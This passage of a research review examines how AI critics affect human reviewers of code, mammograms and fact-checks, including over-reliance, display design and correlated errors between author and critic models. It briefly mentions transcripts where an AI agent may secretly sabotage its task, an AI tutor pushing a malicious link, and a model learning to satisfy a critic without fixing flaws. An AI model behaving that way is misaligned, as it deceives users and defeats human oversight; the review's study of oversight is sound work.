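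The figures for cancers fit the model. The first reader's recall was 86%, and second readers accepted 96% of the correct flags and found 38% of the cancers the first reader had missed, which gives a team detection rate of 88%. The second readers found 20 missed cancers but dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI, so the net gain was only 7. Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were more likely to correct the AI's mistakes than a radiologist's. The second readers seem to have been more sceptical of the AI, which helped them reject its false alarms but also led them to dismiss some real cancers.

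People can be far less sceptical when an AI gives them a verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard risk categories, believing that an AI had suggested a category for each one. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of their ratings were too. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and 46% among the most experienced. The experiment encouraged them to follow the AI, because the first ten suggestions were always correct to build trust.

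Taib and colleagues found the reverse for false alarms. When the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with its help and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the same experiment, gives the example of a healthy patient on whose X-rays the AI had made three false marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this patient when they worked alone, but only two did after seeing the marks.

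One possible reason is that the marks came with scores. The AI had rated the three areas at only 35%, 35% and 10% for suspicion of cancer, and these low scores may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have worried about. Results vary across studies, however. In the laboratory experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, incorrect marks led to more false alarms. A critic that states how serious and how certain each complaint is may be easier to overrule than one that presents every complaint as urgent, but none of these studies tested that with written critiques.

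### Complicated code and AI labels

Many code critics also propose a fix that the programmer can accept with one click. This gives programmers another way to make commission errors, because a complaint can be right while its fix is wrong. For example, CriticGPT's suggestion to use `commonpath()` was wrong for symlinks.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested what makes people accept a bad fix. They asked 385 participants to review a code change that included a proposed revision, which could be correct or incorrect. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code. The researchers also varied whether the revision was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

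Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, because complex code takes more mental effort and leaves people less sure of their own judgement, which makes a ready-made answer more attractive. This is a problem for critics, because reviewers most need help with complex code but are least able to tell whether that help is any good.

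The human or AI label had no statistically supported effect, either alone or in combination with complexity. This suggests that an "AI-generated" notice won't do much to stop people from accepting bad fixes, though it doesn't prove that labels never matter. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes a related experiment that tracked software engineers' eyes as they reviewed code. The engineers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but they didn't review it any more thoroughly.

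Labels did help in the screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues. Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a radiologist, and 13.6% when they didn't. Unlike most people who see an "AI-generated" label, these radiologists had read a one-page summary of how accurate the AI was and how it usually failed. The summary may have made the label more useful, because it told them which mistakes to expect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the research on labels and concludes that the evidence is mixed and depends on the task and on what researchers measure.

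### When relying on a critic makes sense

Reviewers can reasonably search less after a critic has run, because their time is limited and a clean report from a good critic is evidence that the work is sound. If they searched every item as though the critic had never run, they would lose much of the benefit of having one.

In the earlier example of a critic with 80% recall, where a fifth of the items were faulty, about 5% of its clean reports were wrong. Suppose a reviewer can search an item for ten minutes, that this finds the flaw in half of all faulty items, and that finding a flaw saves 120 minutes later. Without a critic, the average saving per item is:

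0.20 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes

This is slightly more than the time the search takes. After a clean report, only about 5% of items are faulty and the average saving falls to about 3 minutes, so the reviewer should skip the search and do something more useful, even though they will miss some flaws it would have found. Those misses are omission errors by the definition used so far, but the policy that produces them is sensible.

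Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when people reading mammograms trust an absence of software marks, they may miss cancers but may also spare healthy people unnecessary tests. The software they studied marked most healthy cases as well as most cancers, so the rare case without marks gave readers useful information. When they reanalysed an earlier clinical trial, they found that readers made better decisions with the software on healthy cases they had been unsure about.

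Reviewers can look at less and still make better decisions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes with and without AI support. According to the summary in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas that contained lesions, looked at less of the breast overall, and were more accurate. A narrower search is therefore not enough to show over-reliance, because concentrating on the places the AI points to is a good strategy if they are usually the right ones.

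The argument depends on how much time a reviewer saves by finding a flaw the critic missed. If that is 2,000 minutes instead of 120, the ten-minute search after a clean report saves about 53 minutes on average and is worth doing. A reviewer might therefore rely on the critic for an internal script but still search a payment system from the beginning.

It also depends on knowing how good the critic is. If the critic in the example had a recall of one-third, about 16% of its clean reports would be wrong, three times as many as the reviewer believed. That recall is realistic, since Pereira and colleagues found that the best code review agents detected about a third of known defects. Recall can differ between kinds of flaw, so a critic that rarely misses a typing error might miss most security holes.

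People don't necessarily notice when a critic gets worse. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the readers who had the software had all used it in the earlier trial, where it missed at most about a third of the cancers in each set. In the new set it missed two-thirds. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought its marks had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting. The readers' trust may have been reasonable in the earlier trial, but they didn't adjust it when the software missed more cancers.

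Familiarity may make this worse. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents and found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience. However, this finding concerns trust in the model that wrote the code rather than in a critic.

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, searching less didn't free up reviewers' time for anything else. The researchers recommend that reviewers finish their own review before seeing the automated one, which would protect their independent search but wouldn't save time.

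The model also gives a minimum standard for relying on a critic completely. If a reviewer only checks the critic's complaints and finds nothing else, s is 0 and the team detects r × a of the flaws. This beats working alone only if r × a is higher than the reviewer's own detection rate. GPT-4's recall was 42%, compared with 50% for unassisted developers, so developers who accepted every correct comment and stopped there would have done worse than they did without GPT-4.

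## Deciding when and how to show the critique

Developers can change how reviewers use a critic without changing the critic. A tool could hold the critique back until reviewers finish their own review, as Tufano and colleagues recommend, or show it only when a reviewer asks. It could show a verdict, such as "this check is insecure", or only the evidence, such as a passage from the Python manual. It could also present the case for each possible verdict instead of for only one.

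Researchers have tested some of these choices much more thoroughly than others. The best evidence concerns how much of the AI's reasoning to show.

### Nine ways to show a fact check

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the right answer.

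The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this job. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded any runs that broke the required format. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 60% of the runs gave the verdict "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

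This assistant is only partly a critic, because it also reports on sentences where it finds nothing wrong. If it calls a false sentence accurate, the effect is similar to a clean report, and if it calls a true sentence inaccurate, the effect is similar to a spurious complaint. Jain and colleagues counted both errors together as AI mistakes, so their results don't show which kind misled people more.

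Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unassisted people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, which was worse than people. Human judgement is most useful on sentences like these, so a display that steers people towards the AI's answer could do the most damage there.

The researchers recruited ten separate groups online, with about 70 people in each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different display. The displays ranged from plain search results to the assistant's full output. One display showed two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These are the main results for the 280 sentences:

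| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

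The figure of about 45% is estimated from the other numbers in that row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in a caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix. Only the lower figure fits the results for sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong.

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong, so most of the overall gain disappeared.

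The difference between these two displays (73.3% and 69.8%) could be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that quotations help and that verdicts with reasoning mislead people when the AI is wrong, but weaker evidence that quotations alone are better on average.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations can still be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong. For example, the AI might find the right web page but misread it. Someone who sees only the quotation may read it correctly, while someone who has just read the AI's explanation may repeat its mistake.

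Warnings didn't prevent the harm. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading, and some also showed the AI's confidence, which was low for all of these sentences. People who saw a verdict with a low confidence score still did significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. Labelling a critic's weaker complaints as uncertain may therefore help less than one would hope.

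In a further test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. People who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI got wrong.

The opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt. People may have ignored them, since this display had twice as much text as the next longest. The assistant also had no training in arguing for both sides, so the result is only weak evidence against showing both sides in general.

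People took longer per sentence with every kind of assistance than without it, and longest with plain search results.

### Making the evidence easy to read

Quotations can only help if people read them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed claims with an AI that gave a verdict and a certainty score. Two documents containing the evidence were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a critic should put a failing test or a passage from a manual next to the complaint instead of linking to it.

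Warren and colleagues found that written explanations reduced how much people checked the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. However, the explanations didn't significantly change how often people followed wrong advice, which was about 36% of the time overall. The researchers showed everyone the AI's verdict, so they did not test showing the evidence alone.

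For the "/safedir" function, a critic could show evidence without a verdict by highlighting the `startswith()` line and reporting that the function opened "/safedir_old/payroll.txt". The reviewer would have to work out that this file is outside "/safedir" and decide whether that matters.

This approach should do more to prevent commission errors than omission errors. The people in the DeepMind experiments had one sentence to judge, so they didn't have to work out where to look. A code reviewer has to search a whole program, and a critic that shows evidence about one line still draws attention to that line. If the critic missed the symlink problem, the reviewer gets no evidence about symlinks. Quotations did no harm in the experiments when the AI was wrong, but that finding may not hold for flaws elsewhere in the code.

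### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

Another option is to show more than one possible answer, which might remind people that the AI could be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini give its two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each. The questions covered expert knowledge, factual searches, long documents, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

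The main comparison used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, but most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right:

| AI's own answer | People without help | People shown two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (could be due to chance) |

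Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but the difference alone doesn't show that. Even if people weighed every suggestion sensibly, they would gain more from correct suggestions, because a correct suggestion gives them the answer and a wrong one usually doesn't. Over-reliance would also have pushed accuracy below the unassisted level when the AI was wrong, but accuracy rose slightly. The margin of error for that change runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a large average loss is unlikely.

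There is some evidence that the suggestions did harm on particular questions. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and most assisted people got the answer wrong, while most unassisted people got it right. Some of these were tedious logic problems where a suggestion offered a tempting shortcut. But only about three people answered each question in each condition, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

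When the AI's own answer was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were then right in 22.0% of cases (the second suggestion was sometimes correct), compared with 28.9% for people who rejected the suggestions. People chose whether to follow the AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the questions they faced.

These questions also left little room for accuracy to fall, since unassisted people got fewer than one in five right when the AI was wrong. In the DeepMind experiments, unassisted people got 61.5% right, and accuracy fell well below that when people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The DeepMind results are therefore much stronger evidence of over-reliance.

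Suggestions seemed to help most when they told people what to look for in a long text. On 16 questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 35% to 54%. Xu and colleagues also noticed that people tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. If reviewers treat a critic's complaints the same way, which complaint comes first could matter a lot.

The researchers tried a third approach, in which the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people to help with those it was unsure about. This helped with some factual searches but failed on every conversation that people had to check for deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The assisting AI split the task into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A critic's checklist could fail in the same way if it covered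 many details but left out the main question.

### Sending only the uncertain items to people

A company could also let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send only the rest to people. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used human judgements for the other 280 sentences. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when people judged those sentences unassisted, and 91.3% when people saw search results and quotations.

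This is one of the clearest cases of a human-AI combination doing better than either part, but the 91.3% figure depends on several favourable conditions:

- Several people judged each sentence and the researchers used the majority verdict. With one person per sentence, the reported figures imply an overall accuracy of about 89.8%.
- People from earlier rounds could take part again, so some had already practised the task. Part of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from this practice.
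- The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which could make the result look slightly better than it would be on new ones.

Even perfect human judgement on the 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The AI made roughly 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were in sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident about them. A code critic that used the same approach would pass some faulty code without human review because it was confident the code was correct.

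The approach also needs the AI's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that it often wasn't. In their main test of 952 questions, sending uncertain ones to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and most people were right on 85 questions, but the system sent only 9 of these to people because the AI was too confident about the rest.

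On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is unfortunate, because people had a lot to contribute on these tasks. On one set of transcripts, where an AI agent might have been secretly sabotaging its task, GPT-5-mini was right 58% of the time. Accuracy would have been 80% if each transcript had gone to whichever of the AI or the people judged it correctly.

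Both studies used models that are now old. A better model would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, so a company would have to check where its reviewers still do better than the AI before deciding what to send them.

### When reviewers get better at the task

Showing quotations no longer helped in a later round, when Jain and colleagues used people with more practice at checking facts. These people's unassisted accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the earlier experiment. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the assistant's full output reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

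When the system sent uncertain sentences to people in this round, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, so most of the benefit came from sending the sentences to people rather than from the quotations. This comparison is fairer than 89.3% against 91.3%, because the assisted and unassisted groups came from the same pool at the same time.

Practised people probably gained little from the AI's search because they could already find the evidence themselves, while its verdicts could still mislead them. Many code reviewers have years of experience, so a display that works for occasional reviewers may not suit them. A company also can't settle which display to use with one test, because its reviewers and its AI critic will both keep improving.

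### Reviewing first and reading the critique afterwards

Reviewing the work before seeing the critique should help most with flaws the critic misses. In the earlier example of work with ten flaws, the team found only six because the reviewer stopped searching after seeing the critique. If the reviewer had finished searching first and then accepted the critic's three additional findings, the team would have found eight.

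Some evidence from simpler tasks supports this. According to Jain and colleagues, 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues shows that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to make an initial decision before seeing it. But making an initial decision is much quicker than searching a whole program for bugs. A developer could also record "no problems found" after a quick look, and the tool couldn't detect that the search was brief.

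Telling people to look at the work before the critique may not be enough, since that instruction didn't protect the mammogram readers studied by Alberdi and colleagues. A stronger version would hide the critique until the reviewer had submitted some findings. Tufano and colleagues did not test their recommendation, so we don't yet know how well it works for code or how much time it takes.

Showing the critique after reviewers have reached a judgment could lead them to under-rely on it. Xu and colleagues suggest that some people rejected correct suggestions about long texts because they had already formed a strong opinion while reading. A reviewer who has just spent forty minutes reading a program and decided to approve it may be reluctant to accept that it has a serious flaw. A failing test that demonstrates the flaw would be harder to dismiss than a written critique.

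### Critiques up front or on request

Developers seem to like seeing an AI review before they start reviewing. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two real pull requests each. An AI assistant gave them a summary and a list of possible problems up front for one pull request, and only answered questions for the other. The researchers designed the question-only version partly in response to the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

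The developers studied by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues generally preferred to see the review up front, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review. The study covered only preferences and experiences, not how many flaws people found. One developer worried about being "colored" by the AI's list and missing something else, so even people who like seeing the critique first may recognise the risk.

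Critiques on request have a different weakness, which is that the reviewer has to know what to ask. Someone who already suspects the file check in the "/safedir" function can ask whether it is safe, but someone who trusts the comment above it probably won't. One developer at WirelessCar wondered whether badly worded questions had partly caused the assistant's unhelpful answers.

Another developer proposed a compromise in which the assistant would first summarise what the code does, and the developer would look for problems before asking the assistant whether there were any more. This would give reviewers the background they want on unfamiliar code without handing them a list of complaints. The summary could still mislead them, for example by repeating that the function only opens files in the safe directory, so it should describe what the code does without judging whether it works.

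Several developers also wanted to use the assistant on their own code before submitting it. They could then fix the obvious problems, and the reviewer would have fewer complaints to read. This is sensible as long as the reviewer doesn't assume that the assistant has already found every problem.

### Prompts that make reviewers stop and think

A tool can also interrupt reviewers with a question before they decide. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. The study did not include an AI critic, so it is about how people rely on the model that produced the work, not on a critique of it.

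After forming a first impression, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. A second group had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked a button to continue. Everyone then gave feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether that feedback identified the seeded errors.

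People prompted to consider the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They did so significantly less often than people who got the "what if" prompt, but the difference from people who got no prompt was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore suggests that the assumptions prompt is better than the "what if" prompt, but doesn't show that either is better than none. People rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it was no better than the assumptions prompt alone. This is a good reason to be cautious about the preferences at WirelessCar.

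The study's results are also inconsistent. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the unadjusted results, but after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 33% for that group, compared with 52% for people with no prompt. They nevertheless describe the two results as consistent. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were hardest, so they may have accidentally coded right answers as wrong. Until this is resolved, the study is weak support for adding prompts.

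Prompts also take time and try people's patience. Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, the interventions that most reduced over-reliance often frustrated people. A reviewer who sees the same question on every pull request may start clicking through it, so it's probably best to save prompts for changes where a mistake would do serious harm. A useful question for the "/safedir" function might be "What does this check assume about folder names?", but nobody in this experiment reviewed code.

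### Which display to use for which task

No single display suits every task. In the table, "tested" means researchers measured people's accuracy, and "proposed" means the idea is plausible but has not yet been tested this way. Most of the advice for code is still only proposed.

| Task | Suggested display | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional reviewers checking facts the AI is unsure about | Search results and quotations, without a verdict | Tested by Jain and colleagues |
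| Practised reviewers checking the same kind of facts | No assistance by default, with quotations on request | Tested that quotations added little and the full output did harm; showing them on request is proposed |
| Finding a detail in a long document | The relevant passage, quoted in the same window | Partly tested in the courthouse study by Worledge and colleagues, where people also saw a verdict |
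| Large or unfamiliar code changes | A neutral summary first, then the critic's complaints after the reviewer's own search | Developers liked having a summary up front; delaying the complaints is proposed |
| Small changes to familiar code | Critique on request | Some developers preferred it; effect on flaws found not tested |
| Code where a missed flaw would be very costly | A full independent review first, then complaints backed by tests the reviewer can run | Proposed |
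| Conversations or logs that might show deception | The whole record, with suspicious passages highlighted | Proposed by Xu and colleagues, after splitting the task into smaller questions failed |
| More items than people can check | Only the items the AI is unsure about, plus a random sample of the rest | Sending uncertain items to people worked for fact-checking but gained little on mixed tasks; adding a random sample is proposed |

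## When the critic makes the same mistakes as the author model

A critic sometimes misses a flaw by chance, and a second run may find it. A critic can also miss a flaw because it shares a misconception with the author model. If both treat `startswith()` as a safe way to check a folder, the author model writes the faulty "/safedir" function and the critic reports no problems.

### How much shared errors cost

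Suppose an author model makes a certain mistake in 20% of the programs where it could occur, and a critic overlooks that mistake 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the mistake remains in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of all the programs. If their errors are fully shared, the critic overlooks the mistake in exactly the programs where the author model makes it, so it catches none of them and the mistake remains in 20%. The critic would still have a recall of 80% in a test where people inserted the same mistake into a random sample of programs.

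Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. If *p* is the error rate of both models and *k* is the correlation between their errors, then:

missed by both = p² + k × p × (1 − p)

| Error correlation (k) | Programs that keep the flaw | Author model's mistakes that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 20% | 0% |

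### How similarly different models err

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. Their measure builds on a simpler score that corrects for chance agreement. Two independent models that are each 80% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If two models with that accuracy are both right or both wrong on 84%, their score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, as in the third row of the table. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

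The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and the researchers couldn't show that similarity causes the higher marks.

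Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

The overlap persists in much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because judges that answered those questions correctly would all be marked wrong.

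Errors overlapped far less, with a correlation of only 0.07, when the researchers paired a frontier model with a small open-weight one. However, the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures shows the trade-off. Suppose a frontier author model makes 1,000 such choices and gets 80 wrong, and each disagreement from the critic counts as a complaint:

| | Frontier critic (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | Small critic (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) |
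|---|---|---|
| Author model's errors caught | 32 | 44 |
| Author model's errors missed | 48 | 36 |
| Spurious complaints | 32 | 304 |

The weaker critic catches more errors because it makes different mistakes from the author model, but seven in eight of its complaints are false alarms. A frontier critic whose mistakes were independent of the author model's would miss only about 6 of the 80 errors.

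Adding more critics and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A human reviewer might therefore do better to read the dissenting opinions than to count votes, but would still have to work out which dissenter was right.

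### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because many models can pick the same attractive wrong option. Code can go wrong in many more ways, yet models often make the same mistakes there too.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave several companies' coding agents the specification for a missile-interception program. They ran the 48 programs that passed a short screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

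Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit were 6, a faulty program would wrongly report that the points don't fit. A critic that took the same shortcut would probably approve the code.

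In a larger study of short programs, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026) also found that programs failed together far more often than they would by chance. Failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, and the overlap grew on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values. Unlike Goel and colleagues, they found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so it isn't clear that better models will always share more errors in code.

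Both studies measured mistakes in writing code, but a model may catch a mistake in review that it would make when writing. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested review more directly. They had 37 models check answers to maths, logic and knowledge questions, and measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers the checker accepted were counted. For example, if 60% of all answers were right and 75% of the accepted ones were right, the gain would be 15 percentage points.

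Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem.

### Should one company's model review another's?

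Companies already sell tools in which one developer's model reviews work by another developer's model. GitHub's coding assistant has an experimental critic called Rubber Duck that uses a Claude model to review work by GPT models and GPT-5.5 to review work by Claude (GitHub, 2026).

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether it works. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code:

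| Author model | Reviewing model | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 failing drafts, and Codex fixed 21 of them. Of Claude's 10 failing drafts, each model fixed 3. If shared errors were the main problem, the other model should have fixed more drafts than the author model in both cases. Claude was the stronger programmer, and Xiang and colleagues think the reviewer's relative strength explains much of the result. Claude also spent more than twice as long on its drafts, so it may have caught most of the errors that a reviewer could find by reading.

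The 13 drafts that Codex broke are weaker evidence against using it as a critic that advises people. The reviewing model had to return a complete program every time, which encouraged it to rewrite working code. A person reading a critique could have rejected the change. The fixes should also be treated with some caution, since at least one only removed formatting that had stopped the test system from reading the program. The study covered one pair of models, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

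A small experiment with written critiques suggests the same. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) had models look for 150 seeded errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, but two reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent.

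Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 documents with complete results, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it matched reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

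Claude had also planted the errors on instruction, so the experiment could understate how much a different model helps catch mistakes that an author model makes without noticing.

### OpenAI's reviewer and code generator

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, but trains it on different tasks for each role. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same model, and CriticGPT still caught many of ChatGPT's bugs. A critic can therefore be useful even if it shares an origin with the author model, though there is a serious possibility that the two will make some of the same errors.

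Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that a reviewer shares the author model's mistakes by comparing reviews of code written by people with reviews of code written by Codex. They collected problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many the newer reviewer found under different limits on how much it could reason. It still found a large share of them under a low limit, but as the limit decreased, that share fell faster for Codex's code than for human code.

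Shared errors could cause this, because a reviewer might need more reasoning to notice a mistake it would tend to make itself. But the problems in Codex's code may also have been harder to find, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The company also found that authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and see no sign so far that using the same model to write and review code has meaningfully weakened oversight.

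Neither comparison can rule out a shared blind spot. The recall test included only flaws that people had already identified, and an earlier OpenAI model had found them first. A mistake that both Codex and its reviewers consistently overlook would be unlikely to appear in that set, however common it was. The response rates have a similar gap because they cover only comments the reviewer made. A better test would use bugs in Codex's code found by other means, such as user reports or system failures.

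Training can add to the problem, because a model trained against a critic may learn to satisfy the critic without removing the flaw.

### Choosing a critic

A different model is worth trying as the critic if it's at least about as capable as the author model. Developers should compare candidates on mistakes the author model has actually made, since a critic with good general recall can still miss the kinds of mistakes it shares with the author model. A different model also has its own gaps. In Song's experiment, some of the spurious complaints were claims that real tools or features didn't exist.

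When only one model is available, it should at least review the work in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models overlooked errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. A new conversation might help the model treat the work as someone else's, but the model will still have any misconception that led to the error. In Song's experiment, Claude's reviews in a new conversation were not significantly better than its reviews in the original one.

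More context helps when the critic would otherwise have to guess. A critic that can see only the "/safedir" function may assume, as the author model did, that no folder has a similar name. If it can also see the rest of the system, it may find a folder named "/safedir_old".

Running the code is a stronger safeguard, because its output doesn't depend on what either model expects. But the output has to be checked against a reliable source. If a critic with the circle misconception writes a test for the geometry program, it may work out the wrong answer and approve the code for matching it. Taking the expected output from a worked example in the specification, or from an older program that people trust, would avoid this.

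The remaining safeguard is a person who concentrates on what the critic tends to miss. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing features, even though it could see the original request. Someone using that critic should check the work against the request line by line, preferably before reading the critique, since reviewers tend to search less once they have one.

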